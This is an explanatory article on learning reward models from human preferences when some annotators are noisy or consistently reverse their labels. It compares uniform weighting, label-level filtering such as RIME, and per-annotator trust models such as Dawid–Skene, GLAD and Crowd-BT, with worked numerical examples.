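# Learning a reward model from adversarial and noisy annotators with a learned trust parameter for each annotator

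## How does an agent learn a reward from people's preferences, and who might mislabel them?

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent, such as a simulated robot or a game-playing program, from people's judgements about which of its behaviours are better. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent receives a number, the reward, after every action and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Somebody has to write the formula for the reward in advance, which can be difficult. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is hard to see which function. A person who could not write that function can still watch two attempts and pick the better one. Preference-based methods collect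 many such choices, fit a reward function to them and train the agent on the result. Christiano and colleagues used 900 choices, made in under an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips.

An annotator is a person or program that compares two behaviours and reports which is better. Each report is called a preference label. Most methods treat all annotators as equally reliable, which works badly when one of them consistently reports the worse behaviour as the better one. Some methods therefore learn a trust parameter for each annotator along with the reward. This number determines how much the annotator's labels count and whether training should reverse them. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) proposed one such method, TriTrust-PBRL (TTP), for simulated robots.

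### From choices to a reward

An annotator compares trajectories, which are recorded stretches of the agent's states and actions, usually shown as video clips a second or two long. A reward model, normally a neural network, assigns a reward r(s, a) to each state and action, and a trajectory τ has the total reward R(τ) = Σ r(s, a), summed over its steps. The reward gap, ΔR = R(A) − R(B), is what matters when comparing two trajectories A and B.

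To connect the gap to a person's choice, nearly all of this work uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons:

P(annotator prefers A) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = σ(ΔR), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as the gap widens. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

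Take two clips of a walking robot, each three steps long. The current reward model gives the steps of clip A 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, which sum to 2.4, and the steps of clip B 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, which sum to 1.2. The gap is 1.2, and σ(1.2) is about 0.77, so the model predicts that an annotator will choose A roughly three times in four. Write y = 1 if the annotator does choose A and y = 0 if the annotator chooses B. The training penalty is the log loss,

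loss = −[ y ln σ(ΔR) + (1 − y) ln(1 − σ(ΔR)) ].

The loss is 0.26 for a label of A and 1.46 for a label of B. Its slope with respect to the gap is σ(ΔR) − y, which is −0.23 for A and +0.77 for B. Training therefore widens the gap a little after a label of A and narrows it more than three times as strongly after a label of B. This is sensible when the model is wrong and the annotator is right, but when the model is right and the annotator is wrong, the mistaken label has a larger effect than the correct one would.

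The formula depends only on the difference between the two trajectories' rewards, so adding the same constant to every trajectory's reward doesn't change its output. A tie is labelled y = 0.5, which pulls the difference towards zero. If the annotator cannot compare the clips at all, the pair is left out of the data.

The formula implies that people almost never err when one clip is far better than the other, but real annotators press the wrong key at some steady rate however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that any answer was random. When the clips' predicted rewards differ by 10, a wrong label adds 10 to the loss under the plain formula and only about 3 under theirs. This limits the damage from occasional slips, but the 10% rate is the same for everyone, so it can't account for an annotator who is wrong most of the time.

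### The training loop

A reward model fitted once to a fixed pile of comparisons is of limited use, because the agent soon starts to behave in ways that no annotator has judged. The usual procedure alternates between asking and training. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, gave it the form on which TTP builds:

1. The agent first explores with no task at all. It earns an artificial reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited (the logarithm of the distance to the k-th nearest one), so that its behaviour is varied enough to be worth comparing. Two clips of random twitching are hard for anyone to judge.
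2. The program draws a large batch of candidate pairs from the recorded experience and sends some of them to an annotator. By default it picks the pairs for which the model's prediction is closest to 50–50.
3. The reward model takes gradient steps on the log loss over all labels collected so far. In practice it is an average of three small networks, with outputs bounded to keep training stable.
4. The program goes back through the whole store of past experience and replaces every recorded reward with the one that the new model assigns.
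5. The agent improves its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, using an algorithm called soft actor-critic. One network, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow an action. Another, the actor, shifts towards actions that the critic rates highly, with a bonus for keeping its choices varied.
6. After a set number of steps in the environment the program returns to step 2 with fresh behaviour to compare.

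The relabelling in step 4 makes the loop practical. Soft actor-critic learns from old experience as well as new, so it needs much less interaction with the environment, but the old experience carries rewards from earlier and worse versions of the reward model. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by using algorithms that learn only from recent behaviour, which need much more experience. Lee and colleagues kept the old experience and corrected its rewards, which made a large difference in their tests on a four-legged walker.

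On the locomotion tasks, each trajectory was 50 steps long, and a round of questions came every 20,000 steps. With 1,400 labels, the agent did as well as one that received the true reward directly. Those labels came from a script that always preferred the trajectory with the higher true reward. The researchers also acted as annotators, and needed 200 labels to teach the four-legged robot to wave a front leg. In another trial, an agent trained on the benchmark's own reward formula had reached top scores by walking on one leg, and 200 human labels produced a more natural walk on two. These trials show that the method works when the labels are good, since the script made no errors and the human annotators had designed the system.

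### Why an early mistake spreads

When an agent learns its reward from preferences, a wrong label can also affect the data collected later, because those data come from the agent's own behaviour, which follows the reward model. In ordinary machine learning, a wrong label damages the model but leaves the rest of the data unchanged. Suppose the first round contains enough reversed labels for the model to rate stumbling above striding. The policy then moves towards stumbling, stumbling fills a growing share of the stored experience, and the next round of questions compares one stumble with another. Comparisons between a stumble and a good stride, which would expose the error, become rarer.

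The rule for choosing which pairs to label can make this worse. It favours pairs the model is uncertain about, so pairs that it ranks wrongly with high confidence are among the last that annotators see.

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes a related effect when free exploration ends and training on the learned reward begins. On two walking tasks with 30% of the labels wrong, performance fell sharply at this changeover. PEBBLE restarts the critic from scratch at that point, and the paper's explanation is that the new critic learns from a biased reward and then steers the policy away from what it had gained by exploring. Christiano and colleagues had also worried about this stage, so for Atari games they fitted the reward model to an initial set of labels before the agent began to learn, to lower the risk of "irreversibly learning a bad policy".

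The main protection against learning the wrong reward is to keep asking annotators for preferences throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their labels at the start, the agent that played Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced endless rallies. Later questions let annotators notice such behaviour and rate it lower. This only helps if the later labels are better than the early ones, so it doesn't correct for an annotator who reverses every answer.

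### Simulated annotators

Honest people are inconsistent, even with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared pairs of language-model answers and judged the same pairs again three days later. They favoured the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Ignoring ties, someone who picks a given favourite with probability 0.8 each time would be expected to repeat their choice at that rate, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The sample is small, and the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. People also disagree with one another. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that the two screened experts who judged each item in MultiPref, a collection of more than 10,000 comparisons of language-model answers, disagreed 50.1% of the time. The experts could also choose a tie, so not all of these disagreements are direct contradictions, and judgements of text are probably more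 a matter of taste than judgements of whether a robot is walking.

Real annotators are slow and expensive, and nobody can look up their true reward function to check what an agent has learned, so researchers test their methods mostly on simulated annotators. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) provides a standard set. Each simulated annotator uses the true reward to compare two trajectories and prefers A to B with probability σ(β ΔR*), where ΔR* is A's true reward minus B's and β, the rationality, sets how closely the choices follow that difference. At β = 0 each choice is a coin toss, and as β approaches infinity the choices become perfect. Other settings control how often the annotator accidentally flips a label (ε), how much it discounts the earlier steps of a trajectory (γ), and the thresholds below which it skips a pair or calls it a tie. The benchmark has six annotators, five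 of which each differ from the perfect one in a single respect.

| Annotator | Setting | Resulting labels |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β → ∞ | Always favour the higher true reward |
| Stoc | β = 1 | Good on wide gaps, near coin tosses on narrow ones |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | The oracle's labels with one in ten flipped |
| Skip | skip threshold above 0 | None when both trajectories earn too little |
| Equal | tie threshold above 0 | A tie when the true gap is small |
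| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Late steps dominate; the first of 50 counts under a hundredth as much as the last |

PEBBLE performed well with the annotators that skip pairs or declare ties. On the four-legged walker, it even did better with them than with the oracle, which has to choose a winner even when two clips are nearly identical. It often performed poorly with Stoc and Mistake, the two annotators that can give plainly wrong labels. Lee and colleagues also tried label smoothing, a standard remedy that trains on softened labels (0.95 instead of 1), but it helped very little.

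All six are limited to a β of zero or above, so their wrong labels are accidents, and the labels as a whole still favour the true reward. Hosseini and colleagues extended the formula to negative values, which gives the three types of annotator that their method has to tell apart. A reliable annotator has β = 1 but can still make mistakes, choosing the better trajectory 77% of the time at a true gap of 1.2 and more than 99% of the time at a gap of 5. A noisy annotator has β = 0 and chooses at random whatever the gap. The participants who agreed with themselves 68% of the time are not noisy in this sense, because their choices still carried information. An adversarial annotator has β = −1 and chooses the better trajectory only 23% of the time at a gap of 1.2.

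Noisy and adversarial annotators both produce bad labels, but nothing can be recovered from the noisy annotator's labels, while an adversarial annotator is as informative as a reliable one if somebody knows to reverse the labels. Because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), reversing every label from an annotator with β = −1 gives exactly the labels of one with β = 1.

### How labels come out backwards

Here, "adversarial" describes only the direction of an annotator's labels, not the annotator's intent. Such labels can come from sabotage, and Hosseini and colleagues cite an attack that corrupts 5% of the preference data for a language model. They can also have more mundane causes.

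A small mistake could reverse an annotator's answers. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors that they could answer with the arrow keys, left for the left clip and right for the right one. Every answer would be reversed if the interface displayed the clips in the opposite order to the one it recorded, or if a contractor believed that the key marked the clip to reject. The instructions for Pong described the agent's paddle as the green one on the right and the opponent's as the orange one on the left. A conscientious contractor who mixed them up would reward the agent for losing.

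Other misreadings reverse only some of the labels. The contractors' sheet contained two tasks for the driving game Enduro, one to pass as many cars as possible and one to stay level with them. An annotator who applied the second rule to the first task would mark down every clip in which the car overtook another, but would still agree with everyone else that being overtaken is bad. A single value of β describes such an annotator poorly, whereas β = −1 fits the broken interface very well.

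Testing each annotator on a few pairs with known answers might catch these errors in a small study, but somebody would first have to suspect a problem, and known answers are scarce in tasks that call for preferences. TTP uses only the labels and an index number that identifies who gave each one. In its robot experiments, no two annotators judged the same pair, so the program could not look for an annotator whom the others outvoted. The question is whether a learner in that position can work out whose labels to follow, ignore or flip without being told. It needs a reward to judge the annotators' labels against, but to learn that reward it needs some idea of whose labels to believe.

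## Why do equal weighting and label-by-label filtering struggle with a consistently wrong annotator?

Uniform weighting, which PEBBLE uses, trains on every label as if all were equally reliable. Label-by-label filtering examines each label separately and discards or reverses the suspicious ones. Neither method uses the record of who supplied each label. Both can still work with one adversarial annotator among several, but they lose much of the information in the labels.

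### What uniform weighting learns

Suppose that a share ε of the labels comes from adversarial annotators (β = −1), the rest come from reliable ones (β = 1), and the program hands out pairs at random. If ΔR is the true reward gap between A and B, a label drawn from this pool favours A with probability

P = (1 − ε) σ(ΔR) + ε σ(−ΔR) = ½ + (1 − 2ε)(σ(ΔR) − ½).

As long as ε is below one half, P is above 50% whenever A is truly better, so with enough labels on any pair, the majority is still correct. However, uniform weighting underestimates the size of the gap. At ΔR = 2, reliable annotators choose A 88% of the time, but with ε = 0.25 the whole pool chooses A 69% of the time. Uniform weighting fits the gap that would produce 69% if everyone were reliable, which is ln(0.69/0.31), or about 0.80. Wider gaps shrink more. A gap of 5 becomes 1.08, and no fitted gap can exceed ln 3, about 1.10, because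 a quarter of the labels are wrong however obvious the answer is.

If every gap shrank by the same factor, an agent would learn much the same behaviour, although soft actor-critic's bonus for varied choices would count for more. Uneven shrinkage can do more damage because it can change the ranking. Suppose trajectory A is 2 better than X and X is 2 better than Y, so A is 4 better than Y, while B is 4.2 better than Y. If annotators compare only A with X, X with Y and B with Y, uniform weighting puts A 0.80 + 0.80 = 1.60 above Y and B only 1.06 above it. It therefore ranks A over B, however many labels it has. Uniform weighting preserves the order within each pair that annotators compare, but not always between trajectories that they never compare directly. The problem disappears if annotators compare every pair of trajectories equally often, since the fitted ranking then follows the number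 of wins.

### What the labels are worth

Fisher information measures how precisely a label lets us estimate the gap ΔR. For a yes-or-no label it is P′² / (P(1 − P)), where P′ is the slope of P with respect to ΔR. When the gap is near zero, P is about ½ and its slope is (1 − 2ε)/4, so the information is (1 − 2ε)²/4. For a reliable annotator it is 1/4, so a label from the mixed pool carries (1 − 2ε)² times as much information as a clean label.

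In a pool of three reliable annotators and one adversarial one (3R1A), each giving one label, ε is 0.25, and the four labels together are worth 4 × 0.5² = 1 clean label. In 3R1N, where the fourth annotator is noisy, only half of that annotator's labels are wrong, so ε is 0.125 and the four labels are worth 2.25 clean labels.

| Pool | Uniform weighting | Fourth annotator dropped | Fourth annotator flipped |
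|---|---|---|---|
| 3R1A | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 3R1N | 2.25 | 3 | no gain over dropping |

An adversarial annotator thus does more harm than a noisy one unless the learner recognises it, in which case it is more useful. The loss is also worse for clearer pairs. At a gap of 2, four labels from 3R1A are worth about half a clean label.

The uniform-weighting column is also the large-sample limit, near a tie, for any method that ignores who gave each label. When the program assigns pairs at random and hides the annotators' names, an adversarial annotator's labels look exactly like random flips. Some label-level methods were built to handle such flips, so they struggle here because they don't use the names, although Hosseini and colleagues describe label-level methods as working outside their intended use when one annotator reverses every label.

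Simulations in Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, support this. The true reward was a weighted sum of features, and between 10% and 40% of labels were flipped at random. The angle between the learned and true weights determines how well the model ranks things. It averaged 22° with uniform weighting and 21° or 22° with every label-level correction tested, but only 9° when the model was trained after every flipped label was restored. The information count predicts this gap. The error should grow by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the flip rate. That factor averages 2.6 over the four flip rates, which turns 9° into roughly 22°. The better corrections restored much of the lost scale but did not improve the ranking.

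### Why training can still collapse

By this count, a pool with a quarter of its labels reversed needs about four times as many labels as a clean one. In practice the damage can be much worse. Cheng and colleagues used PEBBLE to train a simulated robot arm to press a button. The arm succeeded in 93% of attempts with 10,000 labels, 10% of them wrong, but in only 26% with 20,000 labels, 20% of them wrong. By the same count, the first set is worth 6,400 clean labels and the second 7,200. Shannon's capacity for a channel that reverses a share ε of its signals may be a better measure, because these annotators made no errors apart from the flips. By that measure, the first set is worth 5,300 clean labels and the second 5,600. The second set contains slightly more information by both measures, so too little information can't be the whole explanation for its lower success rate.

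Memorisation probably accounts for much of the rest. A reward network has enough capacity to fit individual errors, and it trains on a small set of labels many times. On the two-legged walking task, it made about 150 to 200 passes over 1,000 labels. In another test on the button task, with 20,000 labels and 30% of them wrong, PEBBLE succeeded 22% of the time. A variant that ignored up to 30% of the labels, choosing those with the highest loss, succeeded 74% of the time. The number of labels, the error rate and the training loop were the same, so this comparison isolates the effect of fitting labels that contradict the model.

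Labelling each pair only once makes memorisation easier. If four annotators judge the same pair and one is wrong, the labels pull the predicted probability of the correct preference towards 75%. If only the wrong annotator judges it, the label pulls that probability towards 0%, and no other label directly contradicts it. But spreading labels over more pairs also lets the reward model learn about more behaviours. Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Hosseini and colleagues compared the two arrangements with the same number of labels, so the size of the effect on memorisation is a guess.

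The feedback loop, in which a bad reward leads to bad behaviour and then to uninformative questions, is also mostly conjecture. Isolating it would require training one reward model on behaviour that follows its own mistakes and another on behaviour that doesn't, with equally bad labels. None of these experiments did this. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that flipping an adversarial annotator's labels early corrects the reward before the policy drifts somewhere hard to recover from. Their results fit that explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that the reward model just has better labels.

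Cheng and colleagues give a theorem about one step of the loop, from reward model to critic. If the reward model is off by δ on average, the theorem bounds the critic's error by δ/(1 − γδ), where γ is the discount applied to each later step. This bound is wrong. A reward model that is too high by δ at every step makes the critic too high by δ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = δ/(1 − γ), which is 100δ with their γ of 0.99. A constant error wouldn't change the agent's behaviour, but errors that persistently favour some states over others add up in the same way.

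### How RIME filters and flips

RIME, the method of Cheng and colleagues, is built on PEBBLE and decides what to do with each label by its log loss, which is −ln p if the model gives the reported answer probability p. There are two thresholds:

- RIME trains normally on labels with a loss below the lower threshold.
- It reverses labels with a loss above the upper threshold, which is fixed at 3 ln 10, or about 6.9.
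- It leaves out everything in between.

RIME bases its lower threshold on the smallest loss a flipped label could have. If the loss on every correct label is at most ρ, the model gives each correct answer a probability of at least e^(−ρ). A flipped label then has a probability of at most 1 − e^(−ρ), so its loss is at least −ln(1 − e^(−ρ)), or roughly −ln ρ + ρ/2. RIME estimates ρ from the largest loss among the labels it used in the last update. It then adds a margin, starting at three standard deviations of the losses and falling to one, so that it doesn't throw out good labels when the agent starts doing something new.

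At a 30% error rate, RIME's lower threshold settled at 0.97 on the two-legged walker and 0.71 on the button task. The filter therefore dropped labels to which the model gave less than a 38% chance on the walker and less than a 49% chance on the button task, where this meant nearly every label that disagreed with the model. RIME flips labels much more rarely, because it does so only when the model gives the reported answer less than one chance in a thousand. At a gap of 2, an adversarial annotator's typical label has a loss of 2.1, so RIME discards it and loses the information that flipping would recover. It also discards the 12% of labels on which a reliable annotator picked the worse trajectory by chance, and keeps the 12% on which an adversarial annotator happened to pick the better one.

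The filter checks labels using a model trained on those same labels, so the model must be reasonable from the start. RIME uses a warm start to achieve this. During free exploration, it trains the reward model to predict the exploration bonus, then keeps both that model and the critic when the real task begins. On the two-legged walker with 30% errors, PEBBLE scored 431. Adding only the warm start gave 483, adding only the two thresholds gave 457, and adding both gave 741. The threshold also has to adapt, since the best of five fixed values scored 468 and the strictest, 0.5, scored 98.

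Cheng and colleagues compared the two methods using the same number of labels. The walkers' scores are returns with a maximum of 1,000, and the arm's scores are success rates. Each figure is an average of five runs.

| Task and number of labels | Method | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, 500 | RIME | 909 | 806 | 493 |
| | PEBBLE | 749 | 490 | 230 |
| Four-legged walker, 2,000 | RIME | 484 | 400 | 117 |
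| | PEBBLE | 292 | 171 | 125 |
| Button press, 10,000 | RIME | 99.9% | 92.2% | 38.8% |
| | PEBBLE | 93.1% | 21.6% | 17.8% |
| Hammer, 20,000 | RIME | 46.5% | 41.2% | 1.8% |
| | PEBBLE | 36.6% | 20.0% | 15.7% |

With 20% of labels flipped, RIME's average was higher than PEBBLE's on all four tasks, though the hammer results varied too much between runs to be informative. At 30%, RIME was no better than PEBBLE on two of the tasks. A 3R1A pool has a 25% flip rate, which falls between these two levels, where RIME's performance drops steeply. In the tests by Hosseini and colleagues with one such adversarial annotator, RIME did better than PEBBLE but worse than TTP.

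More labels help RIME up to a point. Doubling the labels at a 30% error rate raised its button-press success from 39% to 80%, while PEBBLE's rose only from 18% to 22%. On the two-legged walker, RIME with 1,000 labels scored 647 at 35% errors, 498 at 40% and 164 at 45%. Using 10,000 labels at 45% errors raised the score only to 313, which is unsurprising because that many labels at that error rate carry about as much information as 100 clean ones.

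RIME has also succeeded with labels from real people. Five students with no robotics background each gave 100 labels, about five minutes' work, to teach a one-legged robot to backflip. Nearly 40% of their labels disagreed with a reward formula written by experts, yet the robot learned consecutive backflips with RIME, which clearly outperformed PEBBLE. The students' mistakes may have been mostly on pairs of similar quality, where a wrong label does less damage than a random flip on a pair with a clear winner. Each student trained a separate agent, so a method that only weighs annotators against one another would have had no second annotator to compare.

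### Blending, capping and cutting

Other label-level methods limit the damage without separating correct labels from wrong ones so sharply. Mixing corrupted preferences (MCP) creates artificial training examples by blending two labelled comparisons. If it combines 70% of a correctly labelled pair with 30% of a wrongly labelled one, the blended target is 0.7, which is much closer to the correct value of 1 than the wrong label's 0 is. The network also has fewer fixed examples to memorise. But blending doesn't change the overall share of wrong labels, so in 3R1A the adversarial annotator still contributes a quarter of the average target.

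TREND trains three reward models. Each selects the labels on which its loss is small and passes them to another model for training, so that a model is less likely to reinforce its own mistakes. TREND also uses a few expert demonstrations, which provide some evidence about the task that doesn't come from the annotators.

R3M adds an adjustable shift to each comparison, so that the predicted probability becomes σ(ΔR + δ_i), and applies a penalty proportional to the size of δ_i. Most shifts stay at zero, but when a label strongly contradicts the model, its shift absorbs part of the disagreement. This in effect caps how much any one label can influence the reward. However, R3M never reverses a label, and Luo and colleagues point out that its theory requires the share of wrong labels to shrink towards zero as the data grow. That condition fails if an adversarial annotator keeps supplying a quarter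 of all labels.

HSBC keeps a set of candidate reward functions and rules some out with each batch of labels. It allows for some errors in each batch so that a few wrong labels don't eliminate the true reward. The more errors it has to allow for, the fewer candidates each batch can rule out.

### Errors that depend on what the annotator is judging

People are more likely to err on some comparisons than on others, and a method can use this if we know what the errors depend on. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye et al., 2026) applies this idea to language models with flipping-aware DPO. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. It treats an answer's reward as proportional to the logarithm of how much more likely the model has become to give that answer since training began. The flipping-aware version uses the formula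 for P from the start of this section, but lets ε vary between comparisons. A logistic regression predicts ε from the lengths of the two answers, how predictable their wording is, and the rewards the model currently gives them.

The predicted ε changes how strongly a label affects the model's training. If the model gives a label a probability of 12%, ordinary DPO gives that label a weight of 0.88. The weight falls to 0.17 when ε is 0.25 and to zero when ε is 0.5. Above 0.5 the weight is negative, so the label trains the model toward the opposite preference.

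In tests on a small language model with 40% of labels flipped, flipping-aware DPO ranked 98.8% of held-out pairs correctly on one data set, compared with 62.0% for the best alternative. On a second data set, the figures were 70.8% and 54.1%. The test suited the method unusually well, because Xu and colleagues generated the flips with the same kind of formula that the method fits, and the chance of a flip closely followed the answers' average length, which the method could measure. Still, the results show how much accuracy can be recovered when something in the data indicates which labels are wrong. An annotator's name can provide that information, as answer length did here.

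Filters do less well when errors depend on features that the filters don't take into account. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) simulates annotators who confuse similar trajectories, are misled by large joint forces, or err on the pairs with the smallest predicted gap. With 10% to 40% of labels wrong, some of these error patterns hurt the filtering method RIME much more than random flips did, and methods without filtering outperformed it in most settings. On the two-legged walker, however, RIME coped better with errors tied to joint forces than with random ones.

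A loss-based filter has trouble finding errors on close pairs because right and wrong labels have similar losses. At a gap of 0.2, a correct label has a loss of 0.60 and a wrong one 0.80. These errors also have little effect on training, so a filter may do more harm by discarding good labels than it does good by catching bad ones. This could explain why the unfiltered methods did so well, though the experiments don't test it directly. An annotator who reverses every label, including those on clear pairs, should be easier to catch.

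### How much one label can reveal

Luo and colleagues calculated how reliably a test can identify a flipped label from that label alone. Even if the true reward gap ΔR is known, and flipped and unflipped labels are equally common, the best possible test is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|ΔR|), which is 23% at a gap of 1.2 and 0.7% at a gap of 5. Identifying every flip among n labels requires gaps on the order of ln n, or 6.9 for 1,000 labels. RIME's threshold for reversing a label happens to correspond to exactly that gap.

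Luo and colleagues' method, RW-DPO, gives each comparison a reliability weight between 0 and 1. The label counts in full at 1, has no effect at ½, and is reversed at 0. A penalty keeps the weight at 1 unless the model contradicts the label. When they tuned the method in simulations to predict clean labels, it mostly reduced the weight of suspect labels and seldom reversed them, because reversing even a few good labels did more harm than reversing a bad one did good. Reversal worked when errors occurred only on very clear comparisons. With settings chosen for reversal, the method reversed 85% of flipped labels when all of them had gaps above 4.5, and 99% of its reversals were correct. When flips could occur at any gap above 1.5, it reversed only 27% of them.

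The evidence was weaker still on a real language model. With 30% of labels flipped, RW-DPO marked 30% of the flipped labels as suspect, along with 13% of the good ones. A separate reward model, used as an automated judge, nevertheless rated RW-DPO's answers above those of a model trained on clean labels 55% of the time, compared with 35% for ordinary DPO. A rival method, PLC-DPO, scored 54% even though its corrections fell on flipped labels no more often than chance, so something other than finding the wrong labels evidently improved its answers. Both methods also ranked fewer clean held-out pairs correctly than ordinary DPO, about 61% against 65%, and this ranking accuracy matters more than the judge's ratings for learning a reward.

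Label-level methods can do some things that one trust parameter per annotator cannot. They work on data with no record of who gave each label, and they can catch a slip by an otherwise reliable annotator or a mistake that every annotator tends to make on the same kind of pair.

When errors come from a particular annotator, it makes sense to pool the evidence by annotator. Suppose that an adversarial annotator labels 25 pairs, each with a true gap of 1.2. The best test based on a single label mistakes the annotator for a reliable one 23% of the time. Checking whether most of the 25 labels agree with the true order leads to that mistake only about once in 600 times. It is then fairly safe to reverse all 25 labels, although it would not be safe to reverse any one of them on the evidence of that label alone. This calculation assumes that the true order is known, whereas a learner has only its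 own estimate.

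## How can one number describe an annotator's reliability?

Statisticians were estimating people's error rates without an answer key long before anyone trained robots from preferences. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, studied patient records, where observers can make mistakes and nobody knows the patient's true response. Their method gives each annotator a table of error rates, whose entries are the chances of reporting answer k when the truth is c. It treats the true answers as hidden quantities and uses expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between two steps. Toloka's documentation for its Crowd-Kit software describes them as follows:

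1. The E-step takes the current error rates as given and calculates how likely each possible answer is to be the true one.
2. The M-step takes those probabilities as given and re-estimates each annotator's error rates.

Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions and two others are right 60% of the time. The first answers no and the other two answer yes. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of no are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4 to 1, so the E-step favours the minority answer. A no from an annotator who is right only 10% of the time would shift the odds by the same factor of nine, but towards yes. The same calculation therefore flips an adversarial annotator's answers without a special rule.

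An annotator's table has twelve free entries when there are four possible answers, but only two when there are two answers, one for each kind of mistake. A comparison of two trajectories needs only one number if the program shuffles which trajectory appears on the left, because wrongly choosing A and wrongly choosing B are then the same kind of mistake. An annotator who always picks the left-hand trajectory will be right half the time and look the same as one who guesses at random.

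### Negative expertise

An accuracy rate also depends on how hard the questions were. In 2009, Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, separated the two with a model called GLAD, which they used to sort images into two categories. The probability that an annotator labels an image correctly is

P(correct) = σ(αβ),

where α is the annotator's expertise and β, which is always positive, measures how easy the image is. Expertise is positive for a reliable annotator, zero for a noisy one and negative for an adversarial one.

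Whitehill and colleagues tested whether modelling image difficulty helps, using 1,000 simulated images, half of them easy enough for everyone to label correctly. On the hard half, good annotators were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. Their method, GLAD, mislabelled 4.5% of the images, compared with 8.4% for Dawid and Skene's method and 11.2% for a majority vote. The paper probably prints the ratio of good to bad annotators backwards, as 25 to 1. With that ratio, a majority vote among 50 annotators would almost never be wrong, whereas the reported 11.2% error rate fits a pool of two good annotators and 48 bad ones.

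The gap between GLAD and the older method comes from the easy images. Averaged over the easy and hard halves, the bad annotators were right 77% of the time and the good ones 97.5%. A method that uses only these averages gives a bad annotator's vote a third of the weight of a good one's. On the hard images, where the votes matter, a bad annotator's vote should get about one eighteenth of the weight.

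GLAD also helped with real annotators, who had to tell smiles of enjoyment from polite ones in 160 photographs. Its labels matched those of two certified experts on 125 photographs, compared with 115 for a majority vote. When the researchers added artificial annotators who tended to give the opposite label, GLAD flipped their labels, while the accuracy of the majority vote fell steeply.

### Two formulas for comparisons

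When an annotator compares two items, a larger gap between their rewards already means an easier question. A model can combine this gap with the annotator's reliability in two main ways.

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, proposed the first, in a method called Crowd-BT. It is a correctness-channel model, in which annotator k reports the reward-consistent label with probability q_k and the reverse otherwise:

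P(k prefers A) = q_k σ(ΔR) + (1 − q_k) σ(−ΔR).

This is the formula for a pool in which a share 1 − q of the labels is reversed, applied to a single annotator. At q = 1 it reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. At q = 0.5 it gives 50% whatever the gap between the scores, so the annotator's labels have no effect on them. At q = 0 it treats every label as reversed.

The second is the signed-trust model:

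P(k prefers A) = σ(α_k ΔR).

*Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2019) derives the formula above from a model of how people judge. Each time an annotator looks at an item with true score s, they perceive s + ε/α, where ε is random noise, and they choose the item with the higher perceived score. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, the difference between two noise terms follows a logistic distribution, which gives the formula. Normally distributed noise instead gives the heterogeneous Thurstone model, in which the normal cumulative distribution function replaces σ.

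Here α measures precision, so it should be positive. Chen and colleagues had criticised an earlier model of this type because a noise level alone cannot distinguish random annotators from malicious ones. Jin and colleagues solved this by assuming that an adversarial annotator perceives C − s instead of s, for some constant C, which has the same effect as making α negative. This gives GLAD's formula with the size of the reward gap in place of β.

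The two models give the same probabilities for the three pure types of annotator, where q is 1, 0.5 or 0 and α is 1, 0 or −1, respectively. They differ for annotators in between. The table compares q = 0.75 with α = 0.5, which give nearly the same probabilities when the gap is close to zero.

| True reward gap | Chance of choosing the better item, q = 0.75 | Chance of choosing the better item, α = 0.5 |
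|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 52% | 52% |
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 2 | 69% | 73% |
| 5 | 75% | 92% |
| 10 | 75% | 99% |

Telling these annotators apart using gaps up to 1 would take a very large number of labels. They differ more clearly on obvious pairs, where the first still mislabels one in four and the second almost none.

The correctness channel therefore suits mistakes unrelated to the items, such as pressing the wrong key, not paying attention, or using an interface that sometimes swaps the clips. Christiano and colleagues assumed that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, which is a correctness channel with q = 0.95 for everyone. The signed scale suits annotators who find it hard to see the difference between items because they lack expertise or the clips are too short.

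If the formula doesn't fit the annotator, the number it produces depends on which pairs the annotator happened to judge. A signed-trust model would give an annotator who reverses one answer in ten, whatever the gap, an α of 0.78 if they judged only pairs with a gap of 1, but 0.43 at a gap of 5 and 0.22 at a gap of 10. Two equally careless annotators could therefore receive quite different trust. Fitting q to an annotator who follows the signed-trust model has the same problem. With a true α of 0.5, the annotator would get a q of 0.76, 0.93 or 0.99 at the same three gaps.

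The choice of formula also changes how much a surprising label affects the reward model. Suppose the model scores A higher than B by 5, and an annotator prefers B. With α = 0.8, the gradient of the loss with respect to this gap has magnitude 0.79. With q = 0.9, which is equivalent near a tie, the magnitude is only 0.05, because the label is treated as probably a mistake. Occasional errors therefore have much less effect under the correctness channel, but a reward model that is confident and wrong will also be slower to recover.

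### Does the choice of formula matter in practice?

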